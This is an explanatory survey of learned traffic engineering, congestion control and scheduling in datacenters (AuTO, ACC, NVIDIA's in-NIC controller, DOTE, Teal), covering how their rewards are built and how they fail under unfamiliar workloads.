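# Learned traffic engineering and scheduling in datacenters, and how such systems fail on unfamiliar workloads

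## What datacenter controllers decide, and what it means to learn them

A datacenter is a building, or a group of buildings, full of servers joined by a network of switches. Cloud operators such as Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out these servers and run their own services on them, and they connect distant datacenters with long-haul links. Software continuously decides which traffic goes first, which route it takes and which machine runs each task, mostly without human supervision. Engineers have traditionally written the rules for these decisions by hand. Such a rule is a *heuristic*, a fixed procedure that is fast and usually good but not guaranteed to be the best. A *learned controller* makes the same decisions with a model learned from data or by trial and error.

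Hand-written rules take a long time to design and become outdated. Chen, Lingys and colleagues (2018) estimate in *AuTO* that designing a new traffic heuristic takes weeks or more, because operators have to gather statistics, analyse them and test settings in simulation. *LDOS*, a SIGOPS article by a university project on learned operating systems, takes its examples from Linux, whose processor scheduler is still based on an algorithm from 1995. According to the same article, a model that replaces a rule needs a lot of training data and takes time to run, and its wrong decisions can be hard to notice and catastrophic.

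### Four decisions

A *flow* is a sequence of packets belonging to one transfer between two machines, and its *flow completion time* runs from the first packet to the last. When flows compete for a link, the network must set how fast each sender transmits and which packets leave the switch first. A sender can measure how much it has sent, how long acknowledgements take and whether packets have gone missing. The flow's final length is often unknown, since a database, for instance, may send partial results while still producing the rest. Switches help by marking packets once a queue passes a set length, the *ECN marking threshold* (for explicit congestion notification), and senders slow down when they receive the marks. On links of 10 gigabits per second, Chen and colleagues want each decision returned in under a millisecond. A bad decision can leave a search query waiting behind a bulk copy,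 or overfill a queue until the switch drops packets.

Traffic engineering splits traffic over the available paths, and it works on a slower timescale. The controller takes the capacity of every link and a *traffic matrix*, a table of how much traffic each source wants to send to each destination, and decides what share of each source's traffic to each destination goes down each path. Operators often judge the result by *maximum link utilization*, the load on the busiest link divided by that link's capacity. If demand pushes this figure above 1, switches queue packets and then drop them. Controllers solve this optimization problem at regular intervals, typically every few minutes, and *Teal* (2022) describes the solving time as a bottleneck now that networks are so large. A poor split can congest the links between whole regions, and operators who worry about this buy spare capacity that then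 sits idle.

A third controller, the allocator, chooses which physical server, or *host*, will run each *virtual machine* (VM), a software computer that shares its host with others. When a customer requests a VM, the allocator uses the cores and memory requested, the free space on each host and perhaps the history of that customer's earlier VMs to make its choice. *Virtual Machine Allocation with Lifetime Predictions* (Barbalho, Kovaleski and colleagues, 2023) describes allocation services that must respond within milliseconds and at high volume. But a VM may run for months, and a poor placement leaves pieces of memory too small for any later request or puts two VMs with heavy workloads on the same host. Moving a running VM takes substantial resources and may interrupt it. Schedulers for batch jobs make a related choice, the order in which jobs get servers, and a bad order keeps many short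 jobs waiting for a long one.

Packet classification is the fastest of the four. A switch or firewall reads a packet's header (addresses, port numbers and protocol) and finds the highest-priority rule that matches. On a 10-gigabit link, the smallest Ethernet packets can arrive about every 67 nanoseconds. Each packet has exactly one right answer, and a wrong one may cut off a service or admit traffic that the firewall should block. Learning can therefore improve only the speed and memory use of the lookup.

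### Where the learning sits

Systems that use machine learning can differ widely in how much they leave to the model. Those that leave the least use it only to predict a quantity, and an ordinary algorithm acts on the prediction. In the VM allocator of Barbalho and colleagues, for example, a model estimates how long a VM will live, and the allocator uses the estimate when it picks a host.

A model can also tune the parameters of an existing algorithm. AuTO learns the byte counts at which a flow loses priority, and each server applies those thresholds with a simple rule. ACC, a later system, learns the ECN marking threshold.

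The model may instead make the decision directly. Sage, a learned congestion controller, takes 69 measurements of a connection as input and sets how aggressively the sender transmits data, with no hand-written rule in between.

In the newest approach, a language model writes the algorithm's code. The code runs like any other program, so the model adds no time to each decision, an advantage SIGOPS points out. Engineers can also read the code before installing it, which nobody can usefully do with a neural network's weights.

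### Training, reward and distribution shift

Training a predictor usually means fitting a model to past records. For a model that predicts VM lifetimes, each record contains what the operator knew when a VM started and how long that VM lasted. The training procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its estimates are close to the recorded lifetimes.

In *reinforcement learning*, the controller has no such list of right answers. It observes a state, takes an action and receives a *reward*, a number that scores the outcome. Training produces a *policy*, a mapping from states to actions. The aim is to maximize the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, at most 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a first, simple design by Chen and colleagues, the state was the list of active and finished flows, and the action gave every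 active flow a priority from 1 to K. The reward was the average throughput of the flows that had just finished, divided by the same average one step earlier. After each round, training adjusted the network's parameters to make actions with better-than-usual rewards more likely in similar states.

During training, the reward is the only expression of the goal, but a sensible reward does not ensure a sensible policy. In *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026), Zhang, Sun and colleagues trained six algorithms in simulation to choose how many copies of a service to run, from one to ten. The reward subtracted 0.01 for each copy at each step and 1 for each breach of the service target, so a single breach outweighed anything the controller could gain in that step by running fewer copies. One algorithm, DDPG, nevertheless settled on a single copy in all five training runs, which minimized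 the penalty for copies but constantly breached the target once the load varied. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mainly to a mismatch between the algorithm's continuous outputs and the whole number of copies it had to choose, though they grant that longer training might have helped.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Ordinary changes in a datacenter can produce it. Gohil, Stojkovic and colleagues, in *When Machine Learning Isn't Sure* (2026), list new hardware, changing software and changing user load among its causes. They trained six kinds of model on measurements from four server types in Google's fleet to predict how heavily a workload would use memory bandwidth. The average error was between 6.6% and 8.5% on those four types, but between 56% and 94% on a fifth type that was absent from training. The simplest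 model, a linear regression, failed along with the neural network. An engineer could have checked these predictions against a simulator, because the design task allowed hours for it, but a controller that must act within a millisecond has no time for such a check.

### Safety, and three ways to decide badly

A controller of this kind is safe if harm to the service stays within bounds when its model is wrong. *SOL* (Wang, Berger and colleagues, 2022), a framework for learning agents on Microsoft's Azure servers, takes roughly this view. Its exact definition of safety varies with the agent's job but always includes protecting customers' service and avoiding wasted resources. One of its agents speeds up a server's processor when the workload would benefit, and it raised performance by up to 41%. Under one failure condition, the same agent increased power draw by 268% without safeguards and by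 18% with them. Only the power figures bear on the agent's safety, since the performance figure describes how well it does on workloads that suit it.

A learned controller can perform well on average and still fail badly under particular conditions. On standard benchmarks, the learned congestion controller Sage has higher average throughput and lower delay than BBR, which is hand-designed. But *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* (Hè, Jin and Apostolaki, 2026) reports that on a fast link with occasional packet loss, Sage's throughput was 94% lower than BBR's. Sage treated each loss as a sign of congestion and sharply reduced its sending rate.

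The comparison with BBR matters, because low throughput alone proves little: on a broken link every controller does badly. Hè and colleagues therefore measure the *performance gap* (their word is regret). For network conditions e it is

R(e) = J(π*ₑ; e) − J(π; e),

where J is the total expected reward, π the learned policy and π*ₑ the best policy for those same conditions. Nobody can compute the best policy for a realistic network, so they substitute whichever of several established heuristics does best. Since the true optimum can only be better, a gap measured this way understates the real one, if anything.

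Bad decisions come in three kinds, which need different remedies. An *illegal* decision breaks a hard constraint, for example by putting a VM on a host without enough memory. Ordinary code can catch most of these before they take effect by comparing the request with the host's free capacity.

A *legal but poor* decision passes every such check but leaves a large performance gap. When Sage slowed down on the lossy link, every sending rate it chose was permitted. Park, a learned load balancer that Hè and colleagues also tested, repeatedly sent small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. Such choices produce no error message, and an operator who sees only the resulting delay may well blame heavy traffic.

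A *late* decision may have been right when the model computed it. Chen and colleagues timed a simple flow scheduler with one hidden layer at 1,000 new flows a second, and it took more than 60 milliseconds to answer in every software framework they tried. A 1-gigabit link can carry 7.5 megabytes in that time, more than the size of at least 95% of the flows in the two production traces they used for reference, so most answers came after the flow had ended. Delays can also be intermittent, because learning agents on a cloud server run at lower priority than the customers' work and a busy host can starve them of resources for a while. Wang and colleagues warn that even an accurate model then acts on stale data.

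Where a controller uses learning affects which of these failures an operator has to worry about. A wrong lifetime estimate can fill the datacenter badly, but it cannot put a VM on a full host as long as the allocator still checks for room. If learned thresholds arrive late, the old ones stay in force, which is usually tolerable. A model that makes every decision itself can fail in all three ways unless something else checks its output. Code written by a language model avoids the delay of running the model, but it can contain bugs like any other code.

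### Hand-set rules fail under mismatch too

These problems are not unique to learned systems. *Information-Agnostic Flow Scheduling for Commodity Data Centers* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2015) presents PIAS, a hand-designed scheme that tries to let short flows finish first without knowing which flows are short. Each switch port has several queues and always serves the highest-priority non-empty one. Every flow starts at the top priority and drops a level whenever the bytes it has sent pass a threshold. Short flows therefore finish before they drop far, while long ones end up at the lowest priority.

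Bai and colleagues set the thresholds by calculating what share of flows should end in each queue, then converting those shares into byte counts using F(x), the measured fraction of flows no larger than x. If the real distribution of flow sizes moves away from F, the same byte counts divide the traffic in the wrong places.

In a small experiment, one server kept fetching 10-megabyte files from two others and 20-kilobyte files from a third, through a switch with two queues and so a single threshold. The right threshold was 20 kilobytes. At 10 kilobytes, the short flows dropped to the lower queue halfway through and got stuck behind the long ones. At 1 megabyte, the long flows stayed in the upper queue too long and held up the short ones there. ECN marking reduced these delays by keeping the queues small.

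Bai and colleagues then ran web-search traffic with thresholds computed for a data-mining workload, in which 82% of flows are under 100 kilobytes, compared with 54% for web search. Short flows still did well. Without ECN, medium-sized flows did worse than under DCTCP, a common congestion-control scheme that uses no priorities; with ECN, they did about as well or better. ECN limited the harm because it works whether or not the thresholds are right. The introduction to the AuTO paper reports that mismatched PIAS thresholds can reduce performance by as much as 38.46%. These are effects of distribution shift, even though PIAS uses no machine learning.

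A learned controller should therefore be compared with a heuristic that is imperfect but properly tuned. Zhang and colleagues attempted this in their simulation. Their heuristic is the standard rule in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services. It multiplies the current number of copies by processor utilization divided by 70%, then rounds up, so four copies at 90% utilization become six. They trained the learned controllers on one randomly wandering load and then tested them on six request patterns. The table gives the average number of breaches of the service target for the rule and for the two strongest learners, PPO and SAC, and how much more each learner cost than the rule.

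| Request pattern | Breaches: rule | Breaches: PPO | Breaches: SAC | Extra cost: PPO | Extra cost: SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41% | 64% |
| Periodic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 36% | 60% |
| Random walk (the training load) | 10.8 | 12.6 | 1.9 | 13% | 28% |
| Bursty | 30.0 | 13.7 | 8.1 | 24% | 48% |
| Steady ramp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18% | 30% |
| Sudden tripling | 15.0 | 19.1 | 18.9 | 43% | 86% |

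The rule was the cheapest usable controller on every pattern. On the three smooth patterns, the learned controllers at best matched its clean record, and they cost more. They did better on bursty traffic, where PPO cut breaches by 54% for 24% more money, a trade that might suit a bank but not a batch-processing firm. The paper's abstract also lists the sudden tripling among the patterns where the rule trails, but the paper's results put the rule slightly ahead there, and training runs varied so much that the difference means little.

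## Learned control of flows and switch queues

Chen and colleagues timed a simple flow scheduler and found that it took more than 60 milliseconds to respond, by which time most flows had ended. They then designed AuTO, which uses neural networks only for decisions that can be delayed. Most flows in a datacenter are short and need a priority immediately, but most of the bytes travel in long flows, which last long enough to benefit from a slow decision.

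### AuTO: learned thresholds, local decisions

In AuTO, each server schedules its own short flows with the demotion scheme of PIAS. This takes only a byte count and a short list of thresholds, which a central machine supplies. That machine runs a model that receives the sizes and completion times of finished flows and returns new thresholds. The reward for each step is

r = (average completion time in the previous step) / (average completion time in this step),

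so a value above 1 means that flows have started to finish sooner. Another model on the same machine takes over the flows that have sunk to the lowest priority and sets the priority, maximum rate and path of each. With 32 servers, the central machine needed about 10 milliseconds per answer. While a server waits, it keeps using the thresholds it has.

Chen and colleagues tested AuTO on those 32 servers, with 1-gigabit links, against two heuristics with four priority levels each. One heuristic ranks flows by size, which it must know in advance. The other, like PIAS, lowers a flow's priority as it sends more data. After AuTO had trained for eight hours on web-search traffic with a constant load and mix of flow sizes, its average flow completion time over the next hour was up to 48.14% lower than the heuristics'. The heuristics' thresholds had been calculated for this same kind of traffic, so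 mismatched thresholds do not explain the gain. Chen and colleagues credit AuTO's ability to change the priority of long flows, which fixed rules can starve. On data-mining traffic, where nearly all flows are short, AuTO did about as well as the heuristics.

The advantage was much smaller on varied traffic. In another experiment, the load and the mix of flow sizes changed every hour for eight hours, and in the last hour AuTO's average completion time was 8.71% lower than the size-based heuristic's. The heuristics did better than AuTO in hours when the traffic matched their thresholds. AuTO had been learning for about eight hours when each percentage was measured, but in the varied run it divided that time among several kinds of traffic. An operator whose workload changes through the day can expect a gain closer to the smaller figure, although that figure comes from a single hour of one run.

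AuTO's thresholds were no better than those from a conventional optimizer. For web search, AuTO put the last of its three thresholds at 64 packets and the optimizer put it at 87, and completion times hardly differed. Most of the 48.14% therefore probably comes from controlling long flows individually. But the learned model can start from a few hours of traffic, while the published flow-size distributions that an optimizer needs took at least weeks to collect.

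Later systems copied this division of labour. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Dynamic Flowlet Switching for DCN*, by Diao, Gu and colleagues, applies it to load balancing. Switches in this system can move a flow to another path whenever the pause between two bursts exceeds a timeout. Too short a timeout makes packets arrive out of order, and too long a timeout leaves few chances to move the flow. In simulation, the best of five fixed values was 400 microseconds at 40% load but 2,000 microseconds at 60%. A central learner therefore sends each switch a new timeout every few tens of milliseconds, and the switch applies it locally. The paper reports a 46% improvement over fixed timeouts, but its evidence comes from simulation and a two-server emulation.

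### ACC: choosing marking thresholds from a menu

While AuTO controls the order in which packets leave, *ACC* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2021), a system from Huawei, controls how early switches signal congestion to senders. A learner inside each switch sets the ECN marking threshold, which consists of three numbers, Kmin, Kmax and Pmax. The switch marks no packets while the queue is shorter than Kmin. Between Kmin and Kmax it marks a growing share of packets, up to Pmax, and above Kmax it marks them all. The senders run DCQCN, a hand-written congestion control algorithm built into many network cards, which lowers a flow's rate when marks come back and raises it when they stop.

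No single setting suits all traffic. The best threshold was 500 kilobytes when eight servers each sent 32 flows to one receiver, but 50 kilobytes when 15 servers each sent eight flows. According to Yan and colleagues, operators spend weeks or months tuning these settings and then usually settle for conservative ones.

A central learner would be impractical because reading four measurements per queue every 100 microseconds from 1,000 switches would produce 476 gigabits of monitoring data per second. Each switch therefore makes its own decisions from these measurements: the queue's length, its output rate, its output rate of marked packets and its current ECN setting. The model receives the measurements for the last three intervals, 12 numbers in all. Yan and colleagues also tried one and five intervals, and found three sufficient.

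The model picks its action from a fixed menu. Kmin can take ten values,

E(n) = 20 · 2ⁿ kilobytes, for n = 0, …, 9,

which run from 20 kilobytes to about 10 megabytes. Kmax is 1, 2, 5 or 10 megabytes and may not be smaller than Kmin, and Pmax is 1% or a multiple of 5%. That leaves several hundred combinations. The steps are fine for short queues because most congestion happens there, while throughput barely responds to changes in Kmax above 1 megabyte.

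The reward combines the use of the link with the length of the queue:

r = w₁ · T + w₂ · D.

T is the output rate divided by the link's capacity. D is 1 − n/10, where n is the smallest step of the menu with E(n) at least as long as the average queue. Suppose a link is 90% utilized and its queue averages 100 kilobytes. The steps are 20, 40, 80 and 160 kilobytes, so the first one long enough is n = 3, and D = 0.7. With the weights that Yan and colleagues recommend for storage, 0.7 and 0.3,

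r = 0.7 · 0.9 + 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.63 + 0.21 = 0.84.

Each further doubling of the queue lowers the reward by 0.03, as much as losing about 4 percentage points of utilization. A fully used link with a 1-megabyte queue would score 0.82, so leaving a tenth of the link idle should score higher if that keeps the queue short. Under a simpler formula, in which D falls in proportion to the queue, queues of 100 and 200 kilobytes in a 10-megabyte buffer would have scored 0.99 and 0.98. Yan and colleagues tried such a formula and found that it made the rewards of different settings too similar for the learner to distinguish.

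ACC learns by *double Q-learning*. A small neural network estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after choosing setting a in state s, and the switch applies the setting with the highest estimate. After observing the reward r and the next state s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = r + γ · Q′(s′, a*),

where a* is the setting that Q rates highest in s′. Plain Q-learning uses the same estimates to pick a* and to value it. Whichever setting has the most inflated estimate then tends to win, and the error passes into the target. Double Q-learning takes the value from Q′, an older copy of the network, which reduces this bias.

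Yan and colleagues first trained the model offline on generated bursts from 2 to 64 senders at loads between 10% and 90%, and on traces from storage, scientific computing and distributed machine learning. They then installed the same model on every switch and let each copy continue learning from live traffic. A reinforcement learner has to *explore*, which means sometimes trying a setting other than the one it currently rates best. In a live network, these trials can disrupt customers' traffic, so ACC makes them exponentially rarer over time. A switch whose traffic changes months later therefore makes few trials that could reveal a better setting.

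### What "applied in production" means for ACC

According to the paper's abstract, Huawei has applied ACC in datacenter networks. The evidence is a year of operation in production datacenters that serve financial firms, with details for one site of about 300 machines on 25-gigabit links. After the switches there changed from static thresholds to ACC, the storage service completed about 20% more operations per second. This before-and-after comparison did not include a group of machines that kept the old settings. Yan and colleagues call the old thresholds well tuned in the abstract, but in their account of the deployment they describe them as the ones the equipment vendors suggested. They also call the deployment small-scale, and they publish no record of how often ACC chose badly during the year.

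In controlled tests, ACC's advantage varied with the baseline and the workload. In a simulation of 288 servers running web-search traffic at 90% load, average completion time was 5.8% lower with ACC than with the thresholds from the original DCQCN paper, and 16.6% lower than with those of a large cloud provider. On a 24-server storage testbed, ACC increased operations per second by up to 30% for file backup, but made almost no difference when servers issued few requests at once. Queues then stayed so short that the switches marked hardly any packets, so the threshold had no effect.

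### How ACC's design limits harm, and what it leaves open

ACC's neural network can only choose from a menu of threshold settings, which excludes nonsensical ones such as a Kmin above Kmax. ACC also acts only about once every ten round trips. DCQCN needs a few round trips to respond to marks, and if the thresholds changed that quickly too, the two controllers could keep reacting to each other's unfinished adjustments. DCQCN still sets every sending rate, so if the learner fails, the network keeps running with static thresholds, as most such networks already do.

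None of this prevents decisions that are allowed but poor. The best threshold differed tenfold between the two bursts described above, and the available thresholds span a factor of about 500, so for any given traffic some of them would waste capacity or build long queues. The reward also covers only the switch's own link and queue, and leaves out flow completion times because a single switch cannot observe them.

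Yan and colleagues tested a version of ACC without offline training by abruptly switching the traffic from web search to data mining after 4.5 seconds. Completion times were high for about a second, then fell below those of the static settings. There was no similar setback when they swapped the workloads again a few seconds later, but by then ACC had already run on both. They argue that operators can tolerate such short lapses, since storage and training jobs run for minutes or hours with repetitive traffic. On their testbed, however, a second is more than 160,000 round trips between racks. The only safeguard they name is *priority flow control* (PFC), in which a switch signals its neighbours to pause before its buffer overflows. PFC prevents packet loss but does not correct the threshold. A guardrail that monitored completion times and restored static settings would address this directly.

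ACC also runs many learners at once. When one switch changes its threshold, senders change their rates, which changes the traffic at other switches. Each learner's environment therefore shifts as the others learn, and what it learned earlier may no longer hold. The switches exchange samples of their experience every few seconds, which Yan and colleagues believe makes the models more stable. Their tests support this for the networks they tried, but there is no proof that the thresholds settle. In simulation, a centrally controlled version had worse completion times. It had to give all switches in a layer the same setting to keep the number of choices manageable.

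### Congestion control inside the network card

In *Reinforcement Learning for Datacenter Congestion Control*, Tessler, Shpigelman and colleagues at NVIDIA (2021) replaced the rate control with a learned policy. Each flow has its own copy of the policy, which runs in the sender's network card, using only that flow's rate and round-trip time. At each step, the policy multiplies the rate by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2, so no single decision can stop a flow or double its rate.

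Here the problem of simultaneous learners is acute, as thousands of flows may share one link without any means of communicating. Standard reinforcement learning algorithms failed in the simulator. Some learned to send very cautiously, others to transmit at full speed regardless of losses. Tessler and colleagues blame a combination of three difficulties. Each learner's surroundings keep changing during training. Each learner also sees only its own flow, which spoils the estimates of future reward that many standard algorithms rely on. Finally, policies that choose actions partly at random never settle into a stable division of the link. Their remedy was a policy without randomness and a reward with a known formula,

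r = −(target − (RTT / base RTT) · √rate)²,

where RTT is the measured round-trip time and base RTT is its value in an empty network. Flows that share a congested link see about the same ratio of the two times. They can therefore all reach the target only if they all send at the same rate, which is the fair outcome. Because the formula is known, training can calculate directly whether a higher or lower rate would have been better, instead of inferring it from trial and error.

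Tessler and colleagues trained the policy with two, four or eight flows converging on a receiver, and tested it with up to 8,192. Its performance declined gradually. The slowest flow ran at 95% of the speed of the fastest with 128 flows, and at 29% with 8,192. At that scale, the link stayed 92% utilized without long periods of packet loss. Two of the three hand-written algorithms in the comparison, HPCC and Swift, did not achieve this. The third, DCQCN, performed better than the learned policy with 8,192 flows. Its slowest flow ran at 64% of the speed of its fastest, and its queueing delay was less than a third as long.

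On real hardware, the neural network was too slow, a problem that had not appeared in the simulator. Fuhrer, Shpigelman and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Reinforcement Learning Datacenter Congestion Control in NVIDIA NICs*, set a limit of about 2 microseconds per decision. The card's processors cannot do floating-point arithmetic and have only hundreds of bytes of memory for the model. Even after compression, the original network needed 450 microseconds, and a simpler one needed 17. They therefore recorded the trained network's decisions and fitted small decision trees to imitate them, using at most ten trees with four levels each. The trees run as if-else code in 0.9 microseconds.

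The trees and the simpler neural network performed almost identically in a simulator that gave both the same 2-microsecond delay. On a cluster with seven real cards and 128 flows, the trees delivered 85% of the link's capacity in useful data and the neural network delivered 39%. The neural network's decisions were as good as before but arrived too late. Testing only in a simulator that assumed too short a delay would have hidden this problem.

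On a 64-server cluster with 100-gigabit links, Fuhrer and colleagues compared the tree-based controller with DCQCN and with their own version of Swift. When many servers sent to one, DCQCN moved slightly more data, but the tree-based controller had much lower delay. With 4,096 flows, it lost an average of 2.8 packets per flow, against 9.1 for Swift and 25.7 for DCQCN. When all servers sent to all others, it beat DCQCN on both throughput and delay. Its one clear weakness was in an exchange of 32-byte messages, where it reacted too quickly and slowed down unnecessarily.

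The trees do not learn after installation. This removes the risks of live exploration and of thousands of policies changing at once, but if the policy handles a workload badly, it will continue to do so until engineers train and install a new version.

It is unclear how far this controller got beyond tests. In 2021, Tessler and colleagues wrote that it was "being productized" for some of the world's largest datacenters. A year later, Fuhrer and colleagues wrote that no learning-based congestion control was in production, and presented their own as a first step. Their live cluster had real network cards and switches, but its traffic came from benchmarks. Neither paper reports results from a customer's network.

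### Networks for AI training

Clusters that train AI models look promising for learned control because their traffic repeats with every training step. Yan and colleagues tested ACC on eight servers with graphics processors (GPUs), and an image-recognition model trained up to 7% faster than with one static setting and 12% faster than with another. Hand-tuning is also difficult in these clusters. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026) lists the difficulty of tuning DCQCN among the problems of current training networks.

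But mistakes do more harm in such a cluster, because the GPUs exchange data in lockstep and one slow flow holds up all of them. According to Khashab and colleagues, a transfer of several megabytes now takes on the order of 100 microseconds. A second of poor thresholds, as in ACC's test with unfamiliar traffic, is long enough for about 10,000 such transfers in a row.

Khashab and colleagues' own system, Spectrum-X, runs in tens of customer clusters with more than a million GPUs in total. It divides control among separate mechanisms, each with its own signal and pace. Switches choose the path with the shortest queue for each packet within hundreds of nanoseconds. Network cards adjust sending rates over a few round trips, guided by a target round-trip time, and respond to ECN marks only when rerouting can no longer relieve a queue. The separation serves the same purpose as ACC's slow pace. Without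 it, a card could slow down needlessly when a brief burst inside the network lengthens round trips. They do not publish the exact rule for changing rates, but they describe no learned component.

Recent research has moved towards slower and more cautious tuning. *Prediction-Guided Control in Data Center Networks* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents Polyphony, a system that adjusts nine settings over minutes, including the marking thresholds for three classes of traffic. A learned model predicts how a change would affect the slowest 1% of flows in each class. The predictions were off by 18% on average, and when Zhao and colleagues applied the settings with the best predictions, all three classes missed their targets. Polyphony therefore measures the live network after every change, learns a correction to the model, and searches mainly near the best settings it has found so far.

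On a testbed of five machines, Polyphony met strict targets for all three classes in under ten minutes. SelfTune, a tuner that uses reinforcement learning without a predictive model, had not met them after an hour. When the workload changed sharply, Polyphony took up to 15 minutes to recover, partly because it searches cautiously near the old optimum, which may be far from the best settings after a change. It moves the search to the current settings once performance has stayed much worse than its recent best for several rounds. The test traffic followed Meta's web, database and data-processing workloads, so the results provide little evidence about performance on AI training traffic.

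People still choose the settings in the training clusters whose operators have published them. *SAKURAONE* (2026) describes a production cluster for developing language models, where engineers tested a range of ECN thresholds on typical training traffic before launch. They chose a Kmin of 2 megabytes, a Kmax of 10 megabytes and a maximum marking probability of 1%, and did not change these values during the observation period, January to March 2025. *Deploying RDMA for Distributed Inference and Training At Scale* (2026) describes adding a software limit on how much data each connection may have in transit, while keeping the existing DCQCN configuration. Zhao and colleagues report that datacenter operators in general typically set such parameters once and revisit them only in an emergency. Among the systems in this section, only ACC has published results from a learned controller on customers'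 traffic.

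## Learned traffic engineering between datacenters

A controller that splits traffic between datacenters acts every few minutes, so a neural network that takes a tenth of a second to run is fast enough, though it would be far too slow inside a network card. The task is hard because the controller must decide for every route in the network at once, before the traffic arrives.

### The optimization problem

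For each pair of sites, the operator lays out a few possible paths in advance, and rₚ is the share of the pair's demand that the controller sends down path p. A pair's shares cannot be negative and must add up to 1. If Dₚ is the demand that path p serves and cₑ is the capacity of link e, the maximum link utilization is

U = maxₑ (Σ Dₚ · rₚ) / cₑ,

where the sum covers all paths that cross link e. One common goal is to make U as small as possible. This leaves room for failures and traffic spikes, as Perry, Frujeri and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Deep Learning Perspective on Network Routing*. Another common goal is to maximize the traffic that gets through while keeping every link within its capacity, in which case some demand may go unserved.

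Suppose one site sends 9 units of traffic to another over two links, with capacities of 10 and 5. If x units take the larger link, then U is the greater of x/10 and (9 − x)/5. These are equal at x = 6, where both links are at 0.6, and any other split makes one of them busier. If an unexpected load of 4 units then appears on the smaller link, that link has to carry 7 units under the old split, so U = 1.4 and the switches drop packets. The best new split uses both links at 13/15 of their capacity, which gives U ≈ 0.87, so the old split's U is 62% higher than the optimum.

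Both goals can be written as linear programs, which a standard solver can solve exactly given the traffic matrix and enough time. In *Teal*'s tests, a commercial solver took almost ten minutes on a network of 754 sites and up to 5.5 hours on one of 1,739. Extra processors helped little, because the usual method improves the solution in many small steps that must be done in order. While the solver runs, the network keeps using the old splits.

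The traffic matrix is also unknown when the controller has to decide. A cloud provider can make its own bulk-transfer applications declare how much they will send, but it cannot get such declarations for its customers' web and video traffic. On Microsoft's network, Perry and colleagues saw customer-facing demands exceed 100 times their average for extended periods. The usual remedy is to predict the next matrix and optimize for the prediction, but this can perform poorly even with the best possible prediction.

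Perry and colleagues illustrate this with two sites, A and B, that each send traffic to D, either directly or through C. Every link has a capacity of 1. In each interval, one site, picked at random, has a demand of 5/3 and the other has 5/6. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is 5/4 for both, and the best plan for that prediction sends two-thirds of each demand directly. The busier site then puts 10/9 on its direct link, more than the link can carry. Sending 60% directly would have kept every link within its capacity in both cases. Training the predictor to minimize its error therefore did not minimize congestion.

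### DOTE: from past traffic to path splits

DOTE, which Perry and colleagues built, computes how to split traffic across paths directly from the 12 most recent traffic matrices, without first predicting demand. A plain five-layer neural network turns the matrices into one number for each path. DOTE then divides each number by the total for its pair of sites to get that path's share of the traffic, so the shares for each pair add up to 1.

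Training uses recorded traffic, for which the next matrix is known. The procedure takes 12 consecutive matrices, lets the network propose splits, and calculates the U that these splits would have produced on the 13th. It then adjusts the network's parameters θ to lower that figure, averaged over a batch of m such samples:

θ ← θ − α · (1/m) · Σ ∇U,

where α is the step size and ∇U is the gradient of U with respect to θ. Nobody has to compute the optimal splits for the training data. Reinforcement learning is unnecessary too, because the formula for U shows directly which way to move. In the two-link example, with the smaller link at 1.4, shifting one percent of the demand to the larger link lowers U by 0.018.

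For any set of traffic matrices, the average of U is a convex function of the splits, so gradient descent on the splits cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Perry and colleagues use this to prove that their method comes arbitrarily close to the best possible average. The proof assumes unlimited training data and a model that can represent any mapping from past traffic to splits. It also assumes that each sequence of matrices is as likely in use as it was in training, so it does not cover distribution shift.

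In tests on recorded traffic from Microsoft's network and two research networks, DOTE performed nearly as well as a hypothetical controller given the next traffic matrix in advance. On Microsoft's full network it took 0.2 seconds per decision, compared with 1 second for a solver working from a single predicted matrix. If a link fails, each site divides the lost path's traffic among its remaining paths in proportion to their shares. For example, if the first of three paths fails, shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become 0, 0.75 and 0.25. This simple rule worked well, and even with many links down, DOTE outperformed a prediction-based controller given the list of failed links in advance, apparently because errors in predicting demand did more harm than the failures.

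Perry and colleagues tested DOTE on altered traffic from GEANT, a European research network, by multiplying every demand by its own random factor. DOTE's average distance from the optimal U was 2% when the factors varied by up to 10% in either direction, 2.9% at 25% and 3.8% at 35%. At the highest noise level, the median distance was 0.01%, but for one traffic matrix in ten it was at least 13%. Independent noise is a mild test, since increases and decreases partly cancel on a link that carries many demands. In the two-link example, nothing offsets the extra load, and deliberate searches for such inputs have found larger gaps for DOTE, Teal and the more recent LMTE.

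In another test, DOTE ran for four weeks without retraining. The table shows its average distance from the optimum, as a percentage, with eight paths between each pair of sites. Abilene is an American research network.

| Network and goal | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, lowest utilization | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| GEANT, lowest utilization | 1.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
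| Abilene, most traffic routed | 1.6 | 2.1 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| GEANT, most traffic routed | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 4.8 |

The decline is slow and does not occur in every case, and Perry and colleagues conclude that monthly retraining could be enough. They give no such figures for Microsoft's network, although its customer traffic was the hard-to-predict kind that motivated their work.

### Teal: a fast substitute for the solver

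Teal addresses the solver's slowness but not the uncertainty about demand. It takes a traffic matrix, the link capacities and four paths per pair of sites as given, and aims to route as much traffic as possible.

The first stage is a *graph neural network*, a model in which connected items repeatedly exchange information. Teal's graph has one node for every link and one for every path, and it connects each path to the links it crosses. A link's node starts with the link's capacity, and a path's node with the size of the demand it serves. In each of six rounds, links and paths exchange information, and then the four paths of each demand exchange information among themselves. A path's node can thus come to reflect that many other demands share one of its links. At the end, six numbers describe each path.

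A second, very small neural network converts the 24 numbers for a demand's four paths into four shares. Teal applies this neural network to each demand separately, so its size does not grow with the number of sites. A single large neural network that handled all demands together needed too much memory on the 1,739-site network, and it allocated 12.9% less traffic on Microsoft's network.

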